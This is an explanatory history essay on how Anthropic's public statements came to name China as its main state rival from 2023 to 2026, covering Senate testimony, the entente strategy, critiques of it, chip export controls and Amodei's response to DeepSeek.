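# How Anthropic came to name China as its main rival, 2024–2026

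## Whom Anthropic named as rivals before October 2024

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that trains and sells a family of language models called Claude. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. In Anthropic's public statements of 2023, the competitors were mostly other American companies, and Dario Amodei warned the US Senate about foreign adversaries without naming them. In October 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and use it to set terms for other states. By May 2026 Anthropic was describing a lead by the Chinese Communist Party as one of the greatest threats to a good outcome.

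Here, a commercial rival is a company that competes with Anthropic for customers, staff, capital or the best model, as OpenAI and Google clearly do. A state rival is a government that Anthropic says must not lead in AI. The two call for different remedies. Congress can regulate an American company, and a competitor may copy a good example. Neither regulation nor example has much effect on a foreign government, so discussions of state rivals tend to turn quickly to chips.

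In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, prepared for a Senate subcommittee that July, Amodei (2023) explained that one can roughly gauge the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. People in the field call the chips, and the processing they do, "compute". Unlike algorithmic efficiency, compute is something companies can buy and governments can withhold. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, which in practice requires paying for a great deal of compute.

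### The break with OpenAI

The founders' reason for leaving OpenAI was based on the same arithmetic. Amodei gave his fullest account of it in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders noticed that AI systems improved at all kinds of cognitive tasks when researchers simply gave them more computation and data. They measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would continue at costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

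By Amodei's account, OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this but disagreed with his group about what followed from it. His group thought that if the technology was going to matter that much for national security as well as the economy, its makers had to deal with models that are unpredictable and hard to control, and with how people and states would use them. The group did not think the leadership took this seriously, and left at the end of 2020. Amodei declined to give the reasons in detail.

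This is one side's account of a competitor, given more than four years after the split. Other accounts have even less detail. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley told Amodei that the press had reported OpenAI's funding from Microsoft as one of his reasons for leaving, then moved on before Amodei had answered. Amodei's account does show that Anthropic measured itself against OpenAI. He described the four years since the split as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building the technology.

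### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explained why the company developed large models instead of limiting itself to research on small ones or to campaigning. Anthropic thought that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within the decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It expected progress on that problem to come mainly from experiments, and thought that experiments on small models would miss too much. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to watch how a method changes as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.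 In a footnote, the company added that outside access to another developer's model would not be enough, because the research requires developing systems in-house.

Anthropic admitted that safety research that needs frontier models could speed up what the company was worried about, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on obsolete systems. It cited its handling of Claude as an example of balancing these risks. It had trained the first version in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

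The essay discusses rivals only in general terms. It names no competitor or country, and it doesn't say that any government has to be kept behind. Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which "corporations or nations" deploy untrustworthy systems, and that it would disrupt power structures within and between countries. Shifts in international power remain a danger even in its most hopeful scenario, where safety proves easy. In the darkest scenario, where safety proves close to impossible, Anthropic saw its role as raising the alarm so that "the world's institutions" could act together, possibly by halting AI progress.

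In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive because the company said so little about incentives or about others in the field. He asked whether and why other labs would pay attention to its safety research, and how Anthropic would deal with governments. The criticism is largely fair. In the essay, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of accelerating deployment but never explains why its existence would make a competitor behave better.

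The company's answer was a "race to the top". It argued that when a frontier lab visibly adopts a safety practice, the others come under pressure to match it, so competition raises standards instead of leading companies to cut corners, as it normally does. In his Senate testimony, Amodei called the safety measures in Claude 2, which Anthropic had released that month, a contribution to such a race, and said he hoped others in the industry would raise the bar further. He also wanted the law to require safety tests. He wrote that these might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary, but that ideally companies would compete to be the first able to deploy the next systems safely.

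He later gave two examples at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic had held back its first Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it was unsure the model was safe and partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic later published a responsible scaling policy, which committed it to stricter security and deployment rules as its models reached set levels of danger. He said the other companies all did the same within a few months.

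The March 2023 essay, written much closer to the time, supports the claim that Anthropic chose to hold Claude back. The claim about the scaling policy is Amodei's interpretation of his competitors' motives, and they may have had other reasons. Either way, the idea assumes that rivals are companies that read each other's policies, hire from the same pool of people and answer to the same legislators.

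### The fundraising deck of spring 2023

Anthropic was blunter about competition when it addressed investors. In April 2023 the technology news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck for Anthropic's Series C funding round. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which summarised the TechCrunch report, the company wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend about $1 billion over the following 18 months building a frontier model, provisionally called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more powerful than existing AI.

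These were large sums for the company at the time. It had raised $704 million in earlier rounds, and the documents confirmed that it had found half of the $300 million it was then seeking at a valuation of $4.1 billion. The money was for compute. Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take 10^25 floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, on tens of thousands of specialised chips. AIwire noted that Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, could perform at most 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the training would take Frontier about 105 days.

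In the passage that people have remembered, Anthropic told investors that models of this kind could begin to automate large portions of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The passages AIwire reproduced from the deck don't explain why. Presumably the best model would bring in the most revenue, which would pay for the compute for the next one, though AI that helps with AI research would have a similar effect.

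OpenAI was the only competitor AIwire named in connection with the plan. Anthropic described OpenAI's ChatGPT as more harmful and less steerable than Claude. The plan concerned a lead among companies. The word "anyone" could include a Chinese company, but the reported text doesn't single one out.

The essay and the deck appeared within about a month of each other, and they are in tension. In March, Anthropic said in the essay that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish its capabilities research for that reason. In April, it emerged that the company was seeking money to build AI ten times more powerful than anything available. The documents don't directly contradict each other, since both rest on the premise that Anthropic must be at the frontier. The deck was also meant for investors, and a company that needs $5 billion has a strong incentive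 to tell them that second place is worthless. Still, the essay alone understates how much Anthropic was already thinking in terms of a decisive lead.

Google, the other big competitor, makes its own frontier models, but it was also a shareholder in Anthropic and supplied it with compute. When Hawley cited press figures of $300 million for the investment and at least 10 percent for the stake, Amodei said they sounded broadly correct. He described the relationship as mostly about hardware, since Anthropic needed chips, and said the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing.

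### Adversaries without a name

The US government had by then begun to treat compute as a strategic good. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The chip rule applied to products that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data slowly enough to escape the rule. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test and set new limits based on processing performance, which covered those versions. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make it harder to reroute chips to China.

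Amodei testified between these two rounds, on July 25, 2023, and his written statement contains the first clear reference to a state rival. He asked why anyone should develop the technology at all if the risks are so severe, and gave three answers. One was that giving it up in the United States would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In its March essay, the company had justified its existence without any such argument.

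His first policy recommendation was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, to maintain its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He listed chipmaking equipment, chips, and trained models, which thieves could "export" by copying them from a company's servers. He noted that governments had already taken some steps. The statement does not contain the word "China", but Washington had restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment and chips nine months earlier, and the senators almost certainly made the connection.

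Amodei also argued that control of the supply chain would give America enough "breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without losing its lead. This argument connected the state rival to the commercial ones, because holding back the adversary would give America room to slow the domestic competitors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows him making the same point aloud and adding that the lead must not pass "to adversaries".

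Amodei did not use the word "China" in more than two hours of testimony, though senators asked him about it. When Hawley asked whether the United States should limit or prohibit components made in China, Amodei replied that he did not know a great deal about that issue and was more concerned about whether the products of the American supply chain ended up in the wrong places. He spoke of a "state actor or criminal or rogue organization" stealing a model. Hawley then asked what a successful invasion of Taiwan by "the Communist government of Beijing" would do to AI production. Amodei said that a very large fraction of the chips pass through Taiwan at some stage and called the island a hot spot. A few minutes later he pressed for faster construction of chip factories in the United States, since the most frightening applications might be two or three years off and the factories five to seven.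 When the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, and whether China was one of them, the other two witnesses answered.

Amodei was nearly as reluctant to name American competitors. He said he did not want to call out any companies, and described a scheme for sharing newly found risks with other labs. He most sharply criticized the industry for releasing large models that anyone can download and run, which he thought was heading somewhere very dangerous. Blumenthal had just raised Meta's LLaMA model as an example, but Amodei spoke only of "much larger entities".

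Amodei spent most of his testimony that day on biology, and a foreign government was not his main worry. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether language models could help people make biological weapons, and expected a substantial risk within two to three years. He was concerned about people who lacked the expertise to make such weapons, a far larger group than the states that already had it. Securing the supply chain came first in his written list of recommendations, but when Hawley asked the witnesses at the end for their one or two most urgent recommendations, Amodei chose safety testing and auditing.

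China did come up by name in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interview ran nearly two hours, with about four minutes on China and more than half an hour on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Amodei had begun his own career in AI at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He told Patel that he first saw the effects of scale there, in Andrew Ng's group, where his task was to build the best speech recognition system he could.

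The idea of a state rival predates October 2024. More than a year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that America had a lead, that adversaries must not take it, and that controlling chips would help to keep it. The later change must therefore be that Anthropic named the adversary and based more of its argument on it.

Anthropic also had less reason in 2023 to think of Chinese companies as competitors. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified beside Amodei, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China. He had visited the country's main AI institutions the month before. He said China clearly meant to lead the world, but its labs had mostly been building copies that were not nearly as good as the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that until the Chinese company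 DeepSeek caught up, only three to five companies could produce frontier models, all in the United States.

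## October 2024: "Machines of Loving Grace" and the entente strategy

In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate to protect America's lead over unnamed adversaries. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published on his own website in October 2024, described what democracies should do with a lead. Most of the essay is about the benefits of AI. Amodei wanted to correct the impression that he was a pessimist, so he sketched how the world might look if everything went right in health, neuroscience, economic development, government and work. The strategy for democracies takes up a few paragraphs of the part on peace and governance.

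Amodei preferred the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He meant a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might arrive as early as 2026.

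A million copies of the AI at the lower speed, ten times a human's, would do the work of ten million people. Amodei guessed that such a system would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, roughly ten times the usual pace. He did not claim that weapons research would speed up as much, but if it did, a one-year lead over a rival would equal ten years of progress at the usual pace.

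### Where China appears in the essay

Amodei mentions China twice. In the section on poverty, he writes that if poor countries' economies grew by 20 percent a year, sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per head in five to ten years. In the section on peace and governance, he recalls that twenty years earlier US policymakers had expected free trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer. He writes that this "very much didn't happen", and that the world now seems headed for a second Cold War with "a resurgent authoritarian bloc".

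When Amodei turns to the strategy, he stops naming China and writes of "authoritarians", "autocracies" and "adversaries", much as he had in the Senate. Most readers probably understood that he meant China, since he had mentioned it a few paragraphs earlier and wanted to withhold the same goods that Washington had been withholding from China since October 2022. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the *Journal of Political Risk*, treats the passage on free trade as a statement of the problem.

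In October 2024, Amodei named China as the country that had disappointed American hopes, but not yet as the opponent that democracies had to beat to powerful AI. He did that in January 2025, when, writing about DeepSeek and chip exports, he contrasted a world in which only America and its allies have powerful AI with one in which China has it too.

### The strategy step by step

Amodei expected AI to reduce disease and poverty, but he saw no strong reason to think it would also favour peace or democracy. Unlike a disease, a human adversary can use AI too. AI also seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He recalled that thirty years earlier the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had written of a final triumph of liberal democracy, and that people had once expected the internet to help bring it about. Amodei now thought that triumph was "perhaps not even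 likely" and would take great sacrifice.

Amodei wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, to protect themselves and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. His "current guess" at the best way to do this was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one. To do so, it would secure its own supply chain, quickly train larger models on more compute, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

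Amodei had recommended most of this in 2023, but at the time he wanted the lead to give America room to regulate its own companies. In the 2024 strategy, the coalition scales quickly and uses its lead for military and diplomatic aims, and he doesn't mention using it to slow down. The strategy also puts Anthropic's American competitors on Anthropic's side, because any American lab that scales quickly adds to the coalition's lead.

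The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Earlier in the essay, he hopes the benefits of AI will include the near-elimination of infectious disease and most cancer, along with very fast economic growth in poor countries.

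Amodei also writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. That is in tension with using AI's benefits as a reward for political support. He does not discuss what the coalition would owe to sick people whose governments refused its terms.

As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Amodei hoped they would eventually be better off taking the same bargain as everyone else, in which they would stop competing with the democracies in return for all the benefits and not having to fight "a superior foe". He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

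He expected AI to help democracy inside authoritarian countries too. Democracies could provide channels of information that autocrats were unable to block. Every citizen might carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia, and get advice on how to rally people against a dictator. This makes it much harder to persuade a ruler to accept the bargain. The country's people might welcome it, but the decision belongs to the ruler, who would receive cures and economic growth but also face an opposition with superhuman advisers.

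### The RAND paper

Amodei took the name "entente strategy" from RAND, an American nonprofit research institute. He wrote in a footnote that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper, and that the paper laid out roughly the strategy he described. The word "forthcoming" was still in the footnote in September 2026, and RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title. The paper may have come out under another name or circulated privately. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024) wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that RAND used the term as well, though he may have learned this from the footnote. Amodei's one sentence is the only description of the paper's argument available to readers.

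RAND's researchers have since published a good deal on AI strategy, but as a whole this work does not endorse the entente. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, offered six archetypal strategies to widen American thinking on the subject. RAND's newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) presented work by researchers who thought some cooperation between America and China would probably leave both better able to avoid bad outcomes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed a strategy that puts avoiding strategic disaster first and is expressly not about winning the race.

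### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* attacked the entente strategy. He defined AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and argued that researchers were closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most alignment work had trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, code and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan.

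Tegmark wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either one reaches AGI. If nobody can control AGI, the coalition gains nothing by building it first. Tegmark expected an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother instead of the eternal 1991 that Amodei hoped for.

Instead, he wanted countries to develop "tool AI" as fast as possible, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Developers of AGI would first have to give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He thought America and China would each adopt such rules because neither government wants to lose power to a machine, and that they would then press other countries to follow.

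The objection depends on AGI being uncontrollable, and Tegmark gives reasons to fear this without proving it. Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the essay, pointed to rough plans for controlling advanced AI. One of them, who shared many of his concerns, concluded that the race to build AGI was not clearly suicidal.

Amodei's essay doesn't help much with this question. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he explained that the earlier essay described a civilization that had already addressed the risks. That assumption is reasonable when writing about a hopeful future, but it is a weak basis for a strategy that includes scaling quickly. A critic who doubts that anyone will solve the control problem in time has little reason to accept a plan that assumes it will be solved.

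Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on which disaster people feared more. He guessed that Amodei saw a 50 to 75 percent chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acted, and a much lower chance of a catastrophe caused by AI itself. Someone with those beliefs could take Tegmark's warning seriously and still prefer the entente.

The best reply is that if China will build AGI whatever America does, then by holding back America gives up its chance of winning and may still suffer the disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose America values loss of control at 0, Chinese-controlled AGI at 20, a world where neither country builds AGI at 80, and American-controlled AGI at 100. Suppose also that a race ends in loss of control half the time, and that America has an even chance of finishing first. The expected value of racing is then 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 30.

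If America holds back and China goes ahead alone, with less hurry and a 30 percent risk of losing control, the result is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. If China holds back too, it is worth 80. Restraint is therefore better if the chance that China will also hold back exceeds (30 − 14) / (80 − 14), or about 24 percent. If America were certain to win the race, the threshold would rise to about 55 percent. If the risk of losing control were 95 percent whoever built the system, the threshold would be about 5 percent, even if America were certain to win. Tegmark's argument is strong if he is right about the risk, but it still requires some chance that China would hold back, unless the race itself adds a great deal of danger.

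His own proposal also has a gap. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control, but doesn't say how a regulator would recognise it. One commenter asked how o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, would be classified. Each government would also have to trust that the other was not building AGI in secret, and another commenter thought compliance would be much harder to verify than with a nuclear agreement.

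### Whether the strategy provokes a race

Whether China holds back depends partly on what America does. Tegmark wrote that if the West pursues the entente, it "virtually guarantees" that China will respond in kind and that both will cut corners on safety. Another forum critic wondered whether Anthropic had helped speed up the international race, because Amodei had advocated the entente and spoken well of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's influential essay on how soon AGI might arrive. The critic wished that the company had done more to work with Chinese AI leaders, and asked what would happen if the coalition raced ahead, found that it could not safely go further, and then needed an agreement with China after years of trying to defeat it.

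One reader asked Tegmark for any reason to believe that China would stay out of the race if the West did. Neither side offered much evidence on this. American chip controls were two years old when Amodei wrote, so his essay cannot have started the contest. But officials in Beijing could reasonably take it as a statement of intent by the head of a leading American lab, and it is unlikely to have made them more willing to hold back.

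### How long a lead would last

Amodei asked only for a temporary lead, but hoped that democracies could turn it into "a durable advantage". Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, gives reasons to doubt that they could. Once one developer has demonstrated a new capability, the cost of copying it usually keeps falling, because chips get better, algorithms need less computation and more people learn the methods. More actors then find the capability worth paying for, and governments may eventually be unable to sustain the effort of keeping it from them. The same trend would make Tegmark's ban on AGI harder to enforce, because governments would have to apply it to ever smaller developers.

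At the growth rates for chip speed and algorithmic efficiency that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, a developer could match a given model two years later with between an eighth and a sixteenth of the chips. Export controls can keep the faster chips from an adversary, but they do much less to stop better algorithms from spreading. Better algorithms alone would cut the number of chips needed to a quarter.

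The coalition would start with a considerable but not permanent lead in compute. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, China would need about two years and four months to do with its current compute what the United States can do today with five times as much.

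The lead could last longer if powerful AI helped the leader build even better AI. Amodei thought this would probably happen, but in another footnote he predicted a smaller effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit progress. If he was right, the leader's advantage would not compound for long, and followers would have a chance to catch up.

Chip controls also depend on allies who bear some of the cost. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) considered controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but warned that they put pressure on the revenue that funds the company's research and development, which benefits American AI hardware.

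### From a lead to a bargain

The coalition would have to turn its lead into military superiority before that lead runs out. Much of Amodei's essay explains why this could be slow. He expects even a country of geniuses to be limited by things such as how long experiments take, how hard hardware is to build and how governments behave. The forum critic who worried about Anthropic's part in the race asked how, given these limits, anyone could gain a military advantage fast enough. Cyberattacks might be quicker, since software can be changed faster than ships or factories. But China has nuclear weapons, and Amodei does not explain how AI would overcome them.

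An adversary that expects to lose also has a reason to act early. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have described a situation they call "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the idea for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A coalition that openly seeks robust military superiority through AI comes close to making such a bid. The sabotage might fail, but the threat of it means the most dangerous period could come before the coalition has a decisive lead, when it would have little to bargain with.

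A government that stopped competing would also have to trust the coalition to keep supplying the benefits, because by then it could do little if the coalition broke its promise. The Paris Peace Forum sees a similar problem for any state that adopts foreign AI, since the state risks becoming dependent and being coerced. America's allies would face this problem too.

### Whether the coalition stays democratic

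Amodei wants democracies to lead so that they can avoid defeat and prevent abuses in authoritarian countries. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, applied the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons for particular people and reasons for everyone to American AI strategy. The distinction fits Amodei's reasons well. Avoiding defeat gives citizens of democracies a reason to support the coalition. Preventing abuses could appeal to anyone, including people in China, but only while the leading governments respect rights themselves.

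In the essay, Amodei discusses how AI might improve democracies through fairer courts, better public services and systems that watch for violations of rights. He gives much less attention to the risk that an elected government could turn the coalition's AI on its own citizens, although it could use propaganda and surveillance as effectively as an autocrat. One commenter on Tegmark's post asked who would control the AI, and wrote that if it was the president, the country would stay a democracy only as long as the president wished. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, later attacked the entente on similar grounds. Its reviewer found the division into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and objected to strengthening the American military under a president the magazine considered an imperialist.

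The compute figures also raise the question of how much of a coalition the entente would be. The United States has 75 percent of the world's capacity and the European Union has 5 percent, so the United States would hold most of the power that Amodei assigns to democracies as a group. Tegmark reported that some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony". A few weeks after Amodei's essay, the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against The AI Dark Arts* (2024) also called on the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, but it started from a defensive agenda and overlapping circles of cooperation. In 2026 Giambertoni described European scepticism about dependence on America as a legitimate response to an asymmetry that had built up over time.

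## January 2025: the essay on DeepSeek and chip exports

In October 2024 Amodei did not name the adversary that democracies should keep away from advanced chips. He named China on January 6, 2025, in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed addressed to Donald Trump's incoming administration. His co-author, Matt Pottinger, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. In *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that if the administration failed to keep America and its allies ahead, another nation, "most likely China", could surpass the United States economically and militarily.

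Amodei and Pottinger thought the export controls had worked so far, citing the unnamed head of a leading Chinese AI firm, who had recently called the embargo on high-end chips his main obstacle. But they worried about a gap in the controls, writing that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They wanted these countries to receive the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also wanted the government to track exported hardware and the largest data centres to stay in the United States and its closest partners.

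Sceptics said these countries would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that the best Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were much less capable than Nvidia's, and that no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China. They also quoted ASML's chief executive, who expected the controls on chipmaking equipment to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

The op-ed appeared before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, so the call for tighter controls was not a reaction to the alarm that R1 caused. DeepSeek had already released V3 around the end of December, and Anthropic had noticed it at the time. Soon after R1's release, Amodei told Jordan Schneider in an interview for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek the likely leader among Chinese developers for over a year.

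### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

V3 is a pretrained language model, trained mainly to predict large amounts of text. To make R1, DeepSeek added a second stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as math and programming problems, and the training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI had released a model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

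Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent after R1 came out. DeepSeek had reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, and many people contrasted this with the billions that American companies were spending. Investors seem to have reasoned that if a good model needed so little computation, the industry would need fewer chips. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out the cost of research, experiments, algorithms and data.

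Amodei published his response, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on January 29. He took DeepSeek's cost figure at face value but called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He considered V3 more important than R1 and praised its engineering. DeepSeek had found better ways to manage the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. It had also gone further than others with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. He thought R1 essentially replicated o1 and was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, unlike o1's.

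### Why cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips

Amodei began with scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve steadily when trained with more computation. He and his co-founders had measured this pattern at OpenAI. As an illustration, he supposed that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

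Better algorithms and chips shift this curve. If an improvement halves the cost of a given result, so that a score of 40 percent costs $5 million instead of $10 million, Amodei calls it a 2x "compute multiplier". He wrote that frontier labs regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and very occasionally one of about 10x.

A company that finds a 2x multiplier could halve its spending. Or it could keep its budget at $100 million, which now buys what $200 million used to buy, and on Amodei's curve its score would rise from 60 to about 66 percent. He argued that companies do the second, and typically spend even more than before, because a smarter model is worth so much to them, so efficiency speeds up progress without reducing demand for chips.

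This economic claim holds only as long as customers or investors will pay for smarter models. They have so far, and by November 2026 chip orders had lifted Nvidia's market value to $4.5 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

Companies had only just begun to scale the second stage of training, which produces reasoning models. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to make a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point". He expected companies to raise their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, when keeping up would again depend on how many chips they had.

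### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. In 2020 his team had estimated a yearly gain of 1.68x from better algorithms, but that estimate left out hardware, and he thought algorithmic progress had sped up since. The new figure is close to what he told the Senate in 2023, when the growth rates he gave for chip speed and algorithmic efficiency came to between 2.8x and 4x a year when multiplied together.

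Amodei then compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. He estimated that V3 was about 2x worse on the scaling curve, roughly the difference that halving the training budget would make, and he thought this estimate was generous to DeepSeek. A year's progress cuts the cost of training a model of equal quality to a quarter, and accepting a model that is 2x worse halves the cost again. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still have been on trend.

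Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to give an exact figure. If it cost $48 million, V3, at $6 million, was eight times cheaper, which matched the trend. If it cost $30 million, V3 was only five times cheaper and lagged the trend. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The last part is doubtful on his own numbers. The factor of eight assumes a full year between the models, but he also wrote that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of about 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, and doubling this for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3 would then have been on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost between $27 million and $38 million, which most people would call a few tens of millions.

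Amodei's main point still holds after the correction. DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and V3 fits a steady fall in costs better than a sudden break. But the estimates come from a competitor. Only Anthropic knows what its model cost, and readers cannot check his factor of two for quality, which is a judgment.

He also distinguished the cost of one training run from a company's total spending. According to reports he could not confirm, DeepSeek owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, so DeepSeek was well funded.

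Amodei did consider it new that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate an expected reduction in cost. In the ChinaTalk interview he called DeepSeek "a new competitor" and said it was perhaps joining the companies able to train the largest models, which he listed as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and possibly Meta and xAI. DeepSeek was therefore becoming a commercial rival of Anthropic while Amodei was starting to present China's government as the state rival.

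### A world with one AI power or two

Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, and wrote that the future depended on whether China could get them too.

If China could get millions of chips, Amodei wrote, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China possessing powerful AI. He did not expect the two sides to stay balanced, because even with equal AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its large industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead in everything.

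Amodei wrote that if China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI. They might then be able to make a temporary lead durable by using AI to build better AI. He had been more cautious about this idea in October. He still presented it only as a possibility, but his argument for export controls now relied on it more. He called well-enforced controls "the only thing" that could prevent China from getting millions of chips, and therefore the most important factor in which of the two worlds came about.

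That also requires Chinese chips to stay well behind American ones for some years, powerful AI to need millions of chips, and powerful AI to arrive before China catches up in manufacturing. Amodei gave reasons for the first condition but mostly asserted the other two. If powerful AI took until the late 2030s, the ten to fifteen years that ASML's chief executive predicted would have passed.

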